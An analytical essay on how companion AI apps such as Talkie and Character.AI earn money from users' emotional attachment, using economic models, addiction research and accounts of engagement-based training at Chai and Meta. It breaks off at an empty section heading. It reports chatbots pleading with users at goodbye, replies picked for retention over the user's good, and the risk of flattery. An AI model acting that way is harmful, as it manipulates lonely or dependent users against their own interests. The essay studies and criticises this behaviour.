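# How companion AI profits from emotional attachment, and what consumer protection law can do about it

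## Companion apps and where their money comes from

A companion app offers an AI character designed for a continuing relationship with the user. The character has a name and a personality, and often a face and a voice. It may play a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a figure from fiction. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI and Talkie, which all run on large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce plausible replies. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), developers add to the model a written description of the character, a store of facts about the user, and cues that make the output feel human, such as typing indicators, programmed pauses and an occasional "um".

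General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the same kind of model as companion apps, and some people talk to them for company too. But companion app makers sell the relationship, while the makers of general assistants sell help with tasks, and any bond a user forms with an assistant is a by-product.

The line between companion apps and general assistants is blurry, and two US states draw it differently. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that retain information between sessions to personalize engagement, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant with a good memory and a warm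 manner could arguably meet California's definition, but it would meet New York's only if it also asked about the user's feelings unprompted. Both laws exempt customer service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical help, which may exclude most general assistants. The companies' own labels are little help in classifying their products, since MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, calls it an entertainment platform, and Character.AI's maker also describes its product as entertainment in court.

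### Attachment, engagement and retention

Attachment is an emotional bond in which the user seeks comfort from the character and is distressed by separation from it. For example, an attached user might open the app after a bad day because only that character can comfort them, and grieve when an update changes its personality.

Engagement is how much people use an app, measured by conversation length, messages sent, time spent in the app and how often they return. Retention is the share of users who are still active, or still paying, after a set time. If 100 people install an app on March 1 and 12 of them open it on March 31, its 30-day retention is 12%. For a subscription, the same calculation uses renewals instead of app opens.

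Companies can measure engagement and retention from their server data, but not attachment, and high engagement doesn't establish it. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*, a report on Character.AI's unhappy users, lists companionship, romance, entertainment and role-play among the things people use the app for. A teenager writing a long adventure story with a pirate may spend as many hours in the app as a widower talking to a simulated friend every evening. Attached users therefore account for an unknown share of the daily hours a company reports, and no public accounts separate out that share.

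### From Replika to the present market

People confided in chatbots long before anyone sold them as companions. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published at MIT in 1966, mostly turned users' sentences back into questions, and Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily they opened up to it. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an empathetic social chatbot. Its operator claims about 660 million users, but no auditor has checked that number.

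Luka launched Replika, an app that gives each user one AI friend, in 2017. The idea came from a model that Luka's founder had trained on the messages of a friend who had died. Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021, opened to the public in 2022. Its users create characters that anyone can talk to, and by 2026 they had made more than 18 million. MiniMax launched Talkie for international users in June 2023 and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, that September.

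Small developers followed in large numbers. Rijo cites Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, which counted 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them released that year. Consumers spent $82 million on such apps in the first half of 2025, 64% more than a year earlier, and revenue per download had risen from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18. The top tenth of apps take 89% of the revenue. If that split held for the half-year, the other 300 or so apps shared about $9 million.

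Revenue has continued to grow since then. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts mobile revenue at $150 million for the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. Rijo gives $162.8 million for romantic and adult apps in the first half of 2026. These sources may define the category differently, so a growth rate calculated from one source's figure to another's would be unreliable.

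### Four things to sell and one large bill

Most apps let people chat for free and charge for extras, most commonly through a subscription. Character.AI's costs $9.99 a month and, according to Sacra's *Character.AI*, includes priority at busy times, faster replies, voice calls with characters and early access to new features. Across the category, fewer than 5% of users subscribe, according to research by the ad quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites.

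**Advertising** brings in revenue from users who don't pay. MiniMax books most of this revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad, so its ad income depends on how many ads users see, which depends on how many people open the app and how long they stay.

**In-app purchases** are one-off payments. MiniMax's users can buy credits, an in-app currency (virtual money spent inside an app), and later exchange them for virtual items. The company distinguishes items that are used up at once from items that last. Talkie's card draws, which give the user a random card, are also in-app purchases.

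Some apps also charge for **a better model or a longer memory**. They usually bundle these into a subscription tier, so the revenue rarely appears separately in their accounts. Longer memory costs more to provide because a language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. For each reply, the app has to resend the character's description, the stored facts about the user and the recent conversation, and sending more text takes more computing.

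The main expense of the business is inference, the computing needed to run a trained model and produce a reply. In the first nine months of 2025, inference made up 92.7% of MiniMax's cost of sales, and most of the rest went to commissions for app stores and other distributors. A companion app pays for every reply, including replies to users who never spend money, whereas a social network or mobile game can serve another hour of use for almost nothing.

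### Talkie and Xingye: ten cents a month

Most companion apps belong to private companies that publish no accounts. MiniMax is an exception because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its prospectus reports revenue separately for Talkie and Xingye, which it treats as one product. The revenue and user figures below come from the prospectus, and the percentages and the last row are calculated by dividing those figures.

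| Talkie/Xingye | Full year 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 (unaudited) | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $14.60m (75%) | $9.90m (73%) | $11.19m (60%) |
| Subscriptions | $3.96m (20%) | $2.92m (22%) | $6.60m (35%) |
| In-app top-ups | $0.90m (5%) | $0.71m (5%) | $0.96m (5%) |
| Total | $19.46m | $13.53m | $18.75m |
| Average monthly users | 14.7m | 12.4m | 20.1m |
| Users who paid at least once | 585,500 | 489,100 | 1,390,400 |
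| Revenue per monthly user, per month | 11 cents | 12 cents | 10 cents |

Talkie and Xingye had 20 million monthly users and earned about ten cents a month from each. The user figures count devices and accounts, so the number of people is somewhat lower. Between the two nine-month periods, the number of users grew by 62% and revenue by 39%.

The product's sources of revenue changed quickly. In 2023 it carried no advertising, and subscriptions made up most of its $758,000 in revenue. A year later, ads brought in three quarters of a much larger total. Subscription revenue then more than doubled while ad revenue grew by only 13%, so the ad share fell to 60%.

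Talkie's number of paying users nearly tripled, but they paid little. Subscriptions and top-ups together came to $5.44 per paying user over nine months, down from $7.42 in the same months of 2024 and less than the price of one month of Character.AI's subscription. MiniMax spreads each fee across the period it covers, so the figure understates what recent subscribers had paid, but not by enough to change the conclusion. MiniMax also reports about 311,000 paying users over those nine months for its video generator, Hailuo AI, whose revenue works out at $56 per paying user, ten times as much. Video is costly to generate, so some of that gap reflects what the user gets. Still, if attachment made people willing to pay a great deal, one would expect to see higher average spending in Talkie's accounts. A small group of users may spend heavily, but the prospectus doesn't break spending down by user.

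The prospectus gives no retention rate either, but its user numbers allow a rough estimate. By the end of September 2025, people had activated Talkie or Xingye on 147 million devices, 51 million of them since January. About 20 million were active in an average month, or one in seven. Most people who try the app evidently don't form a bond that brings them back every month. Maintaining the audience therefore takes a constant supply of new users, who can be expensive to attract. MiniMax spent $84.9 million on promotion across all its products in 2024, nearly three times its total revenue. It has since cut that spending sharply and says it now relies on organic growth.

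It is harder to tell whether Talkie and Xingye make money, because MiniMax reports margins only for its consumer products as a group. In the first nine months of 2024, the two apps brought in all of the company's consumer revenue, $13.5 million, while the cost of sales for consumer products was $16.7 million. Some of that cost may belong to other apps that were not yet earning anything, but Talkie and Xingye still appear to have cost more to deliver than they earned, even before spending on research, staff or marketing. A year later, the consumer group had a gross margin of 4.7%, but Hailuo supplied nearly half its revenue. MiniMax's business of selling model access to other companies had a margin of 69.4%.

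MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists both apps among its products. Their share of the company's revenue fell from 64% in 2024 to 35% in the first nine months of 2025.

### Character.AI: two hours a day, at a loss

Character.AI's users were far more engaged than those of most apps, but the company went bankrupt. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024, Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that also brought the two founders back to Google. On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale.

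The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration about the finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the closest account. Adams said the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day in it. As Rijo points out, that is an extraordinary figure for a consumer app, and Adams did not say whether it dates from before or after the company shut under-18s out of open-ended chats, which it began doing in October 2025. He was also describing a business that was up for sale, so the 120 minutes is probably best read as the top of a plausible range. Another filing from the same week mentions 163 million users, but *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) shows that this covers everyone past and present.

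For most of its history, the company relied on subscriptions, which brought in about $0.6 million a month in January 2024 and peaked at $2.8 million in August 2026. It introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025, and monthly ad revenue rose from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. It added in-app purchases in early 2026. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. Since subscriptions and ads add up to that amount, in-app purchases either earned too little to show up after rounding or were counted as subscription or ad revenue.

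The costs were far higher. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports them from the declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats Koebler's figures. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and another $19.7 million on salaries and benefits. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which Adams called an improvement.

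Computing alone cost more than the company took in during its best month, so it would have lost money even with no staff or legal bills. Lawsuits, including some by families of users who had killed themselves, added to the losses, and the company names legal costs as one cause of the bankruptcy.

August's revenue was roughly 44 cents per monthly user, about four times what Talkie and Xingye earned in 2025, while computing cost about 58 cents. At the list price of $9.99, $2.8 million in subscription revenue would mean about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. Discounts and annual plans would raise that number. A subscriber who chats five times as much as the average user costs perhaps $3 a month in computing, so subscribers look profitable. Other users each brought in at most 21 cents a month in advertising. They probably chat less than subscribers and so cost less than the average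 58 cents, but they would have had to chat far less for the ads to cover them. If this is right, the losses came from the majority who did not subscribe.

The weak point in that conclusion is that the reported computing costs may include training as well as replies. Part of the fall since 2024 certainly did not come from cheaper replies. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company stopped developing its own models after the founders left and switched to open-source ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others.

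Koebler's reading of the bankruptcy as a verdict on the economics of AI in general seems too strong. Character.AI's computing bill halved in two years while its revenue rose, and the company was at the same time turning away its youngest users, fighting lawsuits and losing employees who doubted it would survive. A smaller app with fewer free users, running on a cheap open model from the start, would have different costs and revenue. The growth in spending on romantic apps suggests that some of them may be doing well, though none has published accounts that would confirm it. Character.AI's figures do show that a huge, absorbed audience isn't necessarily lucrative.

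404 Media found that in the months before the filing, the company tightened limits on free use, filled the app with ads and replaced several well-liked models with a new set that one user called "lobotomized". Users wrote hundreds of angry posts on Reddit and started forums devoted to finding an alternative. One popular post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". The anger suggests that many users cared a good deal about their characters, and that a company can't freely switch characters to a cheaper model, because users notice when they talk differently.

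Character.AI's app was still running when the company announced its bankruptcy filing in the Character.AI team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and the company continued to bill subscribers. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A buyer has since signed a $10 million agreement that depends on the transfer of users' chats, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), and 40 state attorneys general want privacy and safety conditions attached to any sale.

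The two companies reached a similar mix of subscriptions and advertising from opposite directions. Character.AI began with subscriptions and added advertising until it supplied 47% of revenue. Talkie and Xingye relied mainly on advertising in 2024 and then shifted toward subscriptions, though ads still supplied 60% of revenue in 2025. In-app purchases were marginal for both companies. On MiniMax's figures, a ban on chance-based purchases would have affected about 5% of Talkie and Xingye's revenue in 2025, assuming that users pay for card draws with top-ups. It would not have affected ads or subscriptions.

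## When the company's revenue and the user's interest come apart

Suppose a companion app's maker could raise or lower each user's attachment, for instance by changing how warm the character is or how much it remembers. A small model can illustrate how much attachment would earn the most money and whether that amount would be good for the user. The model's terms match the ways companion apps earn and spend money, but most of its numbers are invented.

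The company's monthly profit from one user is:

*price × chance of staying subscribed + (ad income per hour − computing cost per hour) × hours + item purchases*

Attachment can affect every part of this sum. An attached user is more likely to renew, spends more hours talking, and has more reason to buy the character a gift. MiniMax's prospectus draws a similar link for engagement, crediting "an increasingly engaged user base" with the growth of the company's advertising business. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) likewise attributes the doubling of consumer revenue to $42.6 million partly to higher engagement, though it no longer shows how much came from Talkie.

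A user's welfare is how well off they are, judged by what they would want for themselves on reflection. The model assumes that welfare rises with attachment up to a point, then falls. Some attachment makes the character's comfort worth having, but a great deal may crowd out sleep, work and other people.

The hourly figures are loosely based on Character.AI, which spent about 58 cents a month per user on computing and earned about 21 cents from ads. The hours are less certain. The company's bankruptcy declaration gave an average of about 120 minutes a day, and an earlier chief executive gave 80, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Both averages probably describe people on the days they open the app. If a typical monthly user chats for two hours on six days a month, each of those 12 hours costs the company roughly 5 cents in computing and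 earns it 2 cents in advertising.

| Attachment (0 to 10) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying subscribed | 50% | 70% | 84% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Hours per month | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Item purchases | $0 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2 | $8 | $30 |
| **User's welfare (points)** | 0 | 12 | **16** | 12 | 0 | −20 |
| Profit: $10 subscription | $4.50 | $6.00 | $6.90 | **$7.20** | $7.00 | $6.60 |
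| Profit: ads at 2¢ an hour, computing at 5¢ | **−$0.30** | −$0.60 | −$0.90 | −$1.20 | −$1.50 | −$1.80 |
| Profit: ads at 5¢ an hour, computing at 2¢ | $0.30 | $0.60 | $0.90 | $1.20 | $1.50 | **$1.80** |
| Profit: paid items only | −$0.50 | −$0.90 | −$1.00 | $0 | $5.50 | **$27.00** |

With a flat subscription, profit peaks at level 6. Up to that point, more attachment raises profit by making renewal more likely. Beyond it, nearly everyone renews anyway, and each extra hour of chat costs the company 5 cents. A subscriber who renews and chats for 10 hours is therefore worth $2.50 more than one who renews and chats for 60, so the most profitable customer would hate to lose the character but rarely talks to it. Welfare peaks at level 4, only slightly below the most profitable level, because computing costs limit how much attachment is profitable. If those costs fell to 2 cents an hour, the most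 profitable level would be 8, where the user gains nothing from the app.

Advertising makes longer conversations profitable only if it brings in more than the computing costs. At 2 cents of income and 5 cents of cost per hour, the company loses money on every hour and has no reason to keep free users talking, except in the hope that some will subscribe. If the two figures are swapped, profit keeps rising up to level 10. This reversal is plausible. Character.AI's monthly ad revenue grew fivefold in 13 months, and AMD, which makes the chips Character.AI moved to, reports that the move halved Character.AI's cost per token (a token is a word or part of one).

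Paid items make it profitable for a company to have a few intensely attached users. Raising a user from level 2 to level 4 costs the company 10 cents, while raising one from level 8 to level 10 earns it $21.50. Among 100 users, with 95 at level 2 and five at level 10, the company makes $135 from the five and loses $85.50 on the rest. The purchases row is the most speculative in the table, and Talkie's low revenue per paying user suggests that such spending is rare there. But some apps do use the character to sell subscriptions or items. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, describes how Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens and has it respond warmly when the user buys something for it.

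Companies mix these models, and the models affect each other. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of AI platforms in general, finds that advertising lowers what consumers will pay for quality, but that capping ads removes revenue that can make quality worth providing. So a rule that pushed companion apps from ads to subscriptions could also change the quality of the free version.

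### Why long sessions are hard to interpret

A company can measure renewals, hours of use and purchases from its own records, but not users' welfare. Platforms usually infer what users want from how they behave. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how that inference can fail even when a platform aims only to improve its users' welfare.

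They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill, or may hope someone will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item, such as a post or video, appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stop. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app.

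Three quantities describe the content. The average value of an item to the reflective side is *v*. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the user still has something to gain from another. And *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, which the authors call "moreishness". If an item's worth of time spent elsewhere has a value of 1, the averages per visit are:

*session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

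*welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)*

In the formula for session length, 1/(1 − q) counts the items the user was glad to see, and p/(1 − p) counts those that came after the user had had enough. These extra items lengthen the session and lower welfare by the same amount. The platform sees only the total, so it can't tell a longer session the user enjoyed from one the user regrets.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so suppose that *v* is 1.5 + 0.4*p*, and *q* is 0.9. With no moreishness, the session lasts 10 items and welfare is 5. At *p* = 0.5, the session lasts 11 items and welfare rises to 6. At *p* of about 0.9, the session lasts nearly 19 items and welfare is zero. If *p* rises further, the reflective side stops opening the app, and use falls from its maximum to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in cases of this kind, the content that maximizes engagement always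 leaves the user with zero welfare. They add that the platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit "cold turkey".

Each reply from a companion app can be treated as an item in the model. A reply that ends on a cliffhanger may be moreish, delightful or both. The model is an imperfect fit because it treats items as independent of one another and assumes that past use doesn't change what the user wants. In a relationship, each conversation depends on the earlier ones.

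Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today raises demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They recorded the time about 2,000 American adults spent in web browsers and on five apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended. They also gave a random group an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own use, which reduced it by 22 minutes a day. Using an economic model based on these results, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use.

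Individuals differ widely from this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also warns against equating overuse with net harm, since people can overuse an app and still benefit from it overall. The brief puts the welfare loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of the yearly benefit to consumers from a single social media platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The participants were adults using social media in 2020, so these percentages don't carry over to companion apps, but the same method could be used to study them.

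### Why users may stay after the app stops helping

In the table, users at level 8 get nothing from the app, yet 95% of them renew. A company that treats its customers this badly would normally lose them to a competitor. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect in AI search and chat services, where competition makes it more profitable to leave ads out of answers because users can freely switch. Users who are emotionally attached to a companion app are less free to switch.

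A switching cost is what a customer loses by changing suppliers. On a social network, that is mostly contact with friends who stay. A companion app has few such ties, but Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that emotional attachment can hold users instead. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes two parts to this loss: the user gives up a source of comfort and may also feel that they are abandoning someone in need. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote a Replika user who knew the character was a program but feared that it would be alone, or cease to exist, if the conversations stopped. A competitor can offer a better chatbot, but not the same character. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) attributes much of a companion platform's value to its control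 over the continuity of the relationship.

A switching cost alone wouldn't keep a clear-headed user in a bad relationship for long. Suppose a user at level 10 loses 20 points of welfare every month, and leaving would cause a one-time loss of 30 points from grief. The user would lose 30 points by leaving now and 50 by staying another month and then leaving, so a patient person would leave now.

But many people give extra weight to the present. If this user counts everything after today at half its value, leaving now still means a loss of 30, because the grief caused by attachment starts at once. Leaving in a month seems to mean a loss of only 25, half of 50. So the user decides to leave next month, but when next month comes, the same reasoning leads them to delay again, and they keep putting it off indefinitely.

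This trap affects only people who keep believing they will leave next month. Allcott and colleagues found that participants underestimated their future use by only about 4%. If companion app users predict their own behavior as accurately, most would eventually realize that they keep putting off leaving, and some would find a way to quit, perhaps by deleting the app on a good day. The trap is therefore more plausible for a minority than for the typical user.

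Attached users do have some power over companies. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, protests from people who had bonded with it led the company to bring it back within days, and Replika's maker reversed its removal of erotic role-play after a similar outcry. Goutbeek cites both cases as signs of how strongly attachment binds consumers, but they also show companies giving in to their customers. Still, these users were protesting sudden changes to a character they loved. Someone who slowly loses touch with friends over a year has no such event to protest, and may not connect the loss with the app.

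### In what sense the objective is misaligned

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of what it wants, such as engagement in place of the user's benefit. An objective is misaligned when pursuing it leads away from the interests of the people the system serves. Both problems can apply to a companion app, and they need different fixes. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a company that wants to help its users but picks a poor measure, so a better measure would solve its problem. If the company in the table made its money from paid items, it could measure welfare perfectly and still prefer level 10, because that level is the most profitable. Knox and colleagues also list misaligned optimization and commercial incentives as separate possible causes of harmful companion traits, though they present these links as hypotheses to test.

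AI researchers also use "misaligned" for a model that has developed goals of its own and pursues them against its developers' wishes. A companion chatbot can work against its user's interests without such goals. Its only goal may be to produce the kind of reply its developers selected, and it can beg a user to stay without wanting company. The company does the optimizing, through its tests, targets and product decisions. This makes the problem easier to fix in one respect, because a company that changes its target can expect the product to change too, whereas a model with goals of its own might behave well in tests and still pursue them afterward.

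The harm doesn't have to be intentional. Suppose a company doesn't measure its users' welfare. One of its teams tests two versions of a character's greeting, finds that slightly more users are still active a month later with one of them, and keeps that version. After fifty such tests, the character may be very good at making lonely people feel needed, though no one ever proposed that as a goal. But if the company learns that its target is hurting people and keeps it anyway, it can no longer call the harm unintentional.

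### Three objections

**Perhaps users value the attachment.** The welfare curve in the table is an assumption, and an outsider who draws it for other people may be expressing distaste for their relationships. A widower who talks to a character every evening might say his welfare peaks at level 9. Grief at parting wouldn't prove him wrong, since people also grieve for pets and spouses, and we don't conclude that those bonds were bad for them. De Freitas argues that AI companions elicit especially strong attachment, but accepts that it can be beneficial and says that the aim shouldn't be to prevent it.

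This objection also has a respectable economic theory behind it. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's model of rational addiction, people take up a habit because they judge it worthwhile, even though they know it will make them want more of it later. If companion app users do the same, their heavy use is like a pianist's daily practice and is not a market failure.

Allcott and colleagues tested part of that theory on social media users. They told participants three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut back. People who took their habits into account would have started cutting back at once, to make the paid weeks easier. The participants predicted quite accurately that their habits would persist, but their early reduction was only about 12% of what would be expected from fully forward-looking people.

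The objection still has force, and the best way to respect it is to let users judge for themselves how much use is good for them. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what a person wants now and serving what they want on reflection. Their example is giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants it but also wants to quit. By that standard, an attachment that the user would choose again on reflection counts as a benefit, even if it looks odd to others. In the phone experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

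**Manipulation may drive customers away.** People resent pressure and can easily switch to one of hundreds of other companion apps, and a company known for clingy characters should find it harder to attract new users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which a specially built chatbot responded to goodbyes with pleas and teasers. These kept people talking longer by provoking curiosity or anger, with no sign that enjoyment played a part. Among the participants whose continued conversations the researchers coded, three quarters said again that they wanted to go, and customers who feel that way may not renew their subscriptions.

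The risk that users who feel pressured will cancel is probably the strongest restraint on companies under the present system, but it is a weak one for dependent users. A company can see a longer conversation in its data the same day, but a cancellation comes weeks later, when it is hard to trace to any one message. The users who dislike pressure most may also be the least attached, who leave early and bring in little revenue. If so, the restraint protects casual users better than dependent ones.

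**Heavy users can lose the company money.** Both the table and Character.AI's accounts show this. The cost of computing gives a company good reason to limit conversation, which weakens any claim that companion app companies must want their users online all day. But a company can limit hours and still profit from attachment. A subscription company can cap daily messages and keep charging users who can't bear to cancel, and a company selling items needs only a few big spenders. Cheaper computing would also give companies less reason to limit conversation.

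### Evidence that would settle it

Each view predicts different behavior from users who are given more control. Researchers could repeat the phone experiment on a companion app by offering a random group of attached users a tool to limit their own time, or a switch that turns off pleas at goodbye. Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features from addictive ones in the same way. They expect people who enjoy a feature to choose in advance to keep it, and people with a self-control problem to choose to restrict it. If most attached users chose not to use these controls, the case for intervention would be much weaker.

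Researchers could test whether switching costs keep users on an app by letting a random group take their character, with its memories, to a competing app. If many left, that would suggest they had felt stuck, but if hardly any did, they probably like the app they have. De Freitas proposes a different test: strengthen users' attachment experimentally and see whether a character's displays of distress then keep them longer. If attachment makes no difference, there is less reason to think that users stay because they care.

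Resolving the dispute about manipulation and lost customers would require data on long-term retention. A company could remove emotional goodbyes for a random half of its users and compare the two groups' renewals after six months. This would show whether the pressure is profitable once annoyed customers have had time to leave. To find out whether profit comes from people the app is harming, researchers would need to match each user's spending records, which only the companies hold, with that user's answer about whether they would choose the relationship again.

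## How engagement becomes a training target

A company can improve its product one message at a time by testing one greeting against another. It can improve the product much faster by using its records of user behavior to shape the language model that writes every message. Chai, Meta and MiniMax have published accounts of doing this, and their methods broadly share five steps.

1. The company logs conversations, storing each reply along with the messages that led up to it.
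2. Software labels each reply by what the user did next, for example 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if they didn't. Nobody has to read the conversation.
3. Engineers train a reward model on the labeled replies. This second model, often much smaller than the chatbot, learns to predict the label a new reply would get, and the prediction serves as a score.
4. The company puts the scores to use. The app can have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one with the highest score, or engineers can train the chatbot itself to write high-scoring replies.
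5. The company runs an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version while another keeps the old one, and compares how much the two groups use the app.

If the new version wins, its conversations supply the data for the next round. Of the two options in step 4, choosing among drafts leaves the chatbot unchanged, but the company pays for every draft, including the ones no user sees. Training costs more at the start, but afterward one draft is enough.

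### Chai's experiments of 2023

Chai is an app whose characters play friends, mentors and fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the app's maker, Chai Research, built a reward model from users' behavior. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even then. The company trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.

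The researchers tried several automatic labels. One counted a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least one or two more messages. Another counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one. Training on star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies, lengthened conversations less than training on these labels.

Chai then used the reward model to choose among four drafts. Suppose a user writes that their boss shouted at them again. The drafts and scores here are invented:

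| Draft reply | Predicted chance that the user writes back |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry. Get some sleep, it may look better tomorrow." | 81% |
| "You could write down what he said and take it to HR." | 86% |
| "That's awful. What did he say?" | 92% |
| "Something happened to me today too. I'm not sure I should tell you." | **95%** |

The app sends the last reply. At one in the morning, the first might be the kindest, but it scores lowest because a user who takes its advice stops typing.

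Small differences in these scores add up over a conversation. If every reply has the same chance *c* of getting an answer, the average conversation lasts 1/(1 − *c*) user messages. Raising that chance from 90% to 94% makes the average conversation two thirds longer, from 10 messages to nearly 17, even though the change is too slight to notice in any single reply.

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length in short A/B tests, usually over twelve hours. For the more promising reward models, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. They report that conversations grew by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. Their summary presents the second gain as a result of the first, but the retention figure comes from a test in which conversations grew by only 17%:

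| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that to 13.

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The gap between the first two rows is probably real, given margins of error of about 4.5 points on each retention figure. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a long session mixes messages the user valued with messages that merely kept them talking. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have brought more of them back than prolonging the conversation did. Retention is only a proxy for the user's benefit, but a company that wants users to return has some reason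 not to maximize the time they spend in each conversation.

Generating sixteen drafts per reply instead of four made conversations another 14% longer but quadrupled the computing cost of the drafts, so Chai's researchers stayed with four. They also found that giving the reward model ten times as much training data helped more than twice as much as making it ten times larger. A company with many users has more of this data, an advantage that a small rival can't easily buy.

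The paper is best read as a company's working report, because most of its authors worked for the business whose product they praise, and they posted it with "X%" in place of a few results.

### CharacterFlywheel: engagement training at Meta

Meta's AI Studio lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind these characters, starting from its open 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. The stated goal was to improve the "breadth and depth" of engagement.

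Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which users were active. Depth is the average number of messages sent that week by users who were active at least once. Suppose one person chats every day and sends 200 messages, another chats on one day and sends 10, and a third never opens the app. Breadth is then 38% and depth is 105 messages.

#### Why Meta needs stand-in models

To train a language model, engineers calculate how a tiny change in each of its parameters would raise or lower a score. They can't do this for engagement, because no formula connects a parameter to whether someone opens Instagram the following week. Meta can only release a model and measure engagement after a week. Nie and colleagues therefore built proxies for engagement that score a reply immediately.

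The most important is a preference model. Paid annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then choose the more engaging of two possible next replies. From these choices, the preference model learns to give each reply a score *r*, such that

*chance that an annotator prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

A one-point lead means that annotators would choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%.

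The researchers also trained models to predict whether real users would respond to a reply by writing back within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or sending written feedback. Only the predictions for writing back and giving a thumbs-up were reliable enough to use.

Meta used both kinds of score to choose examples for its next chatbot to learn from. Its models each wrote several replies to messages from real conversations. Engineers selected the best replies using the preference score, supplemented by the behavior predictions, and trained the next chatbot to imitate them. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes new replies and engineers adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. For this step, they used the preference model but not the behavior predictions. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when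 the chatbot is thanking them or saying good night, so a chatbot trained directly on that signal could learn to flatter.

User behavior therefore affects the model less directly at Meta than at Chai. Meta uses it as a source of conversations, to help choose training examples and, through A/B tests, to check whether a new version has worked. But the reward in the final stage of training is based on annotators' opinions of what is engaging. Engineers also train the model on each reply separately, with the earlier conversation fixed, so the score doesn't reflect how the reply affects the user a month later. The A/B tests wouldn't show that either, because they last seven days.

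#### What the fifteen versions achieved

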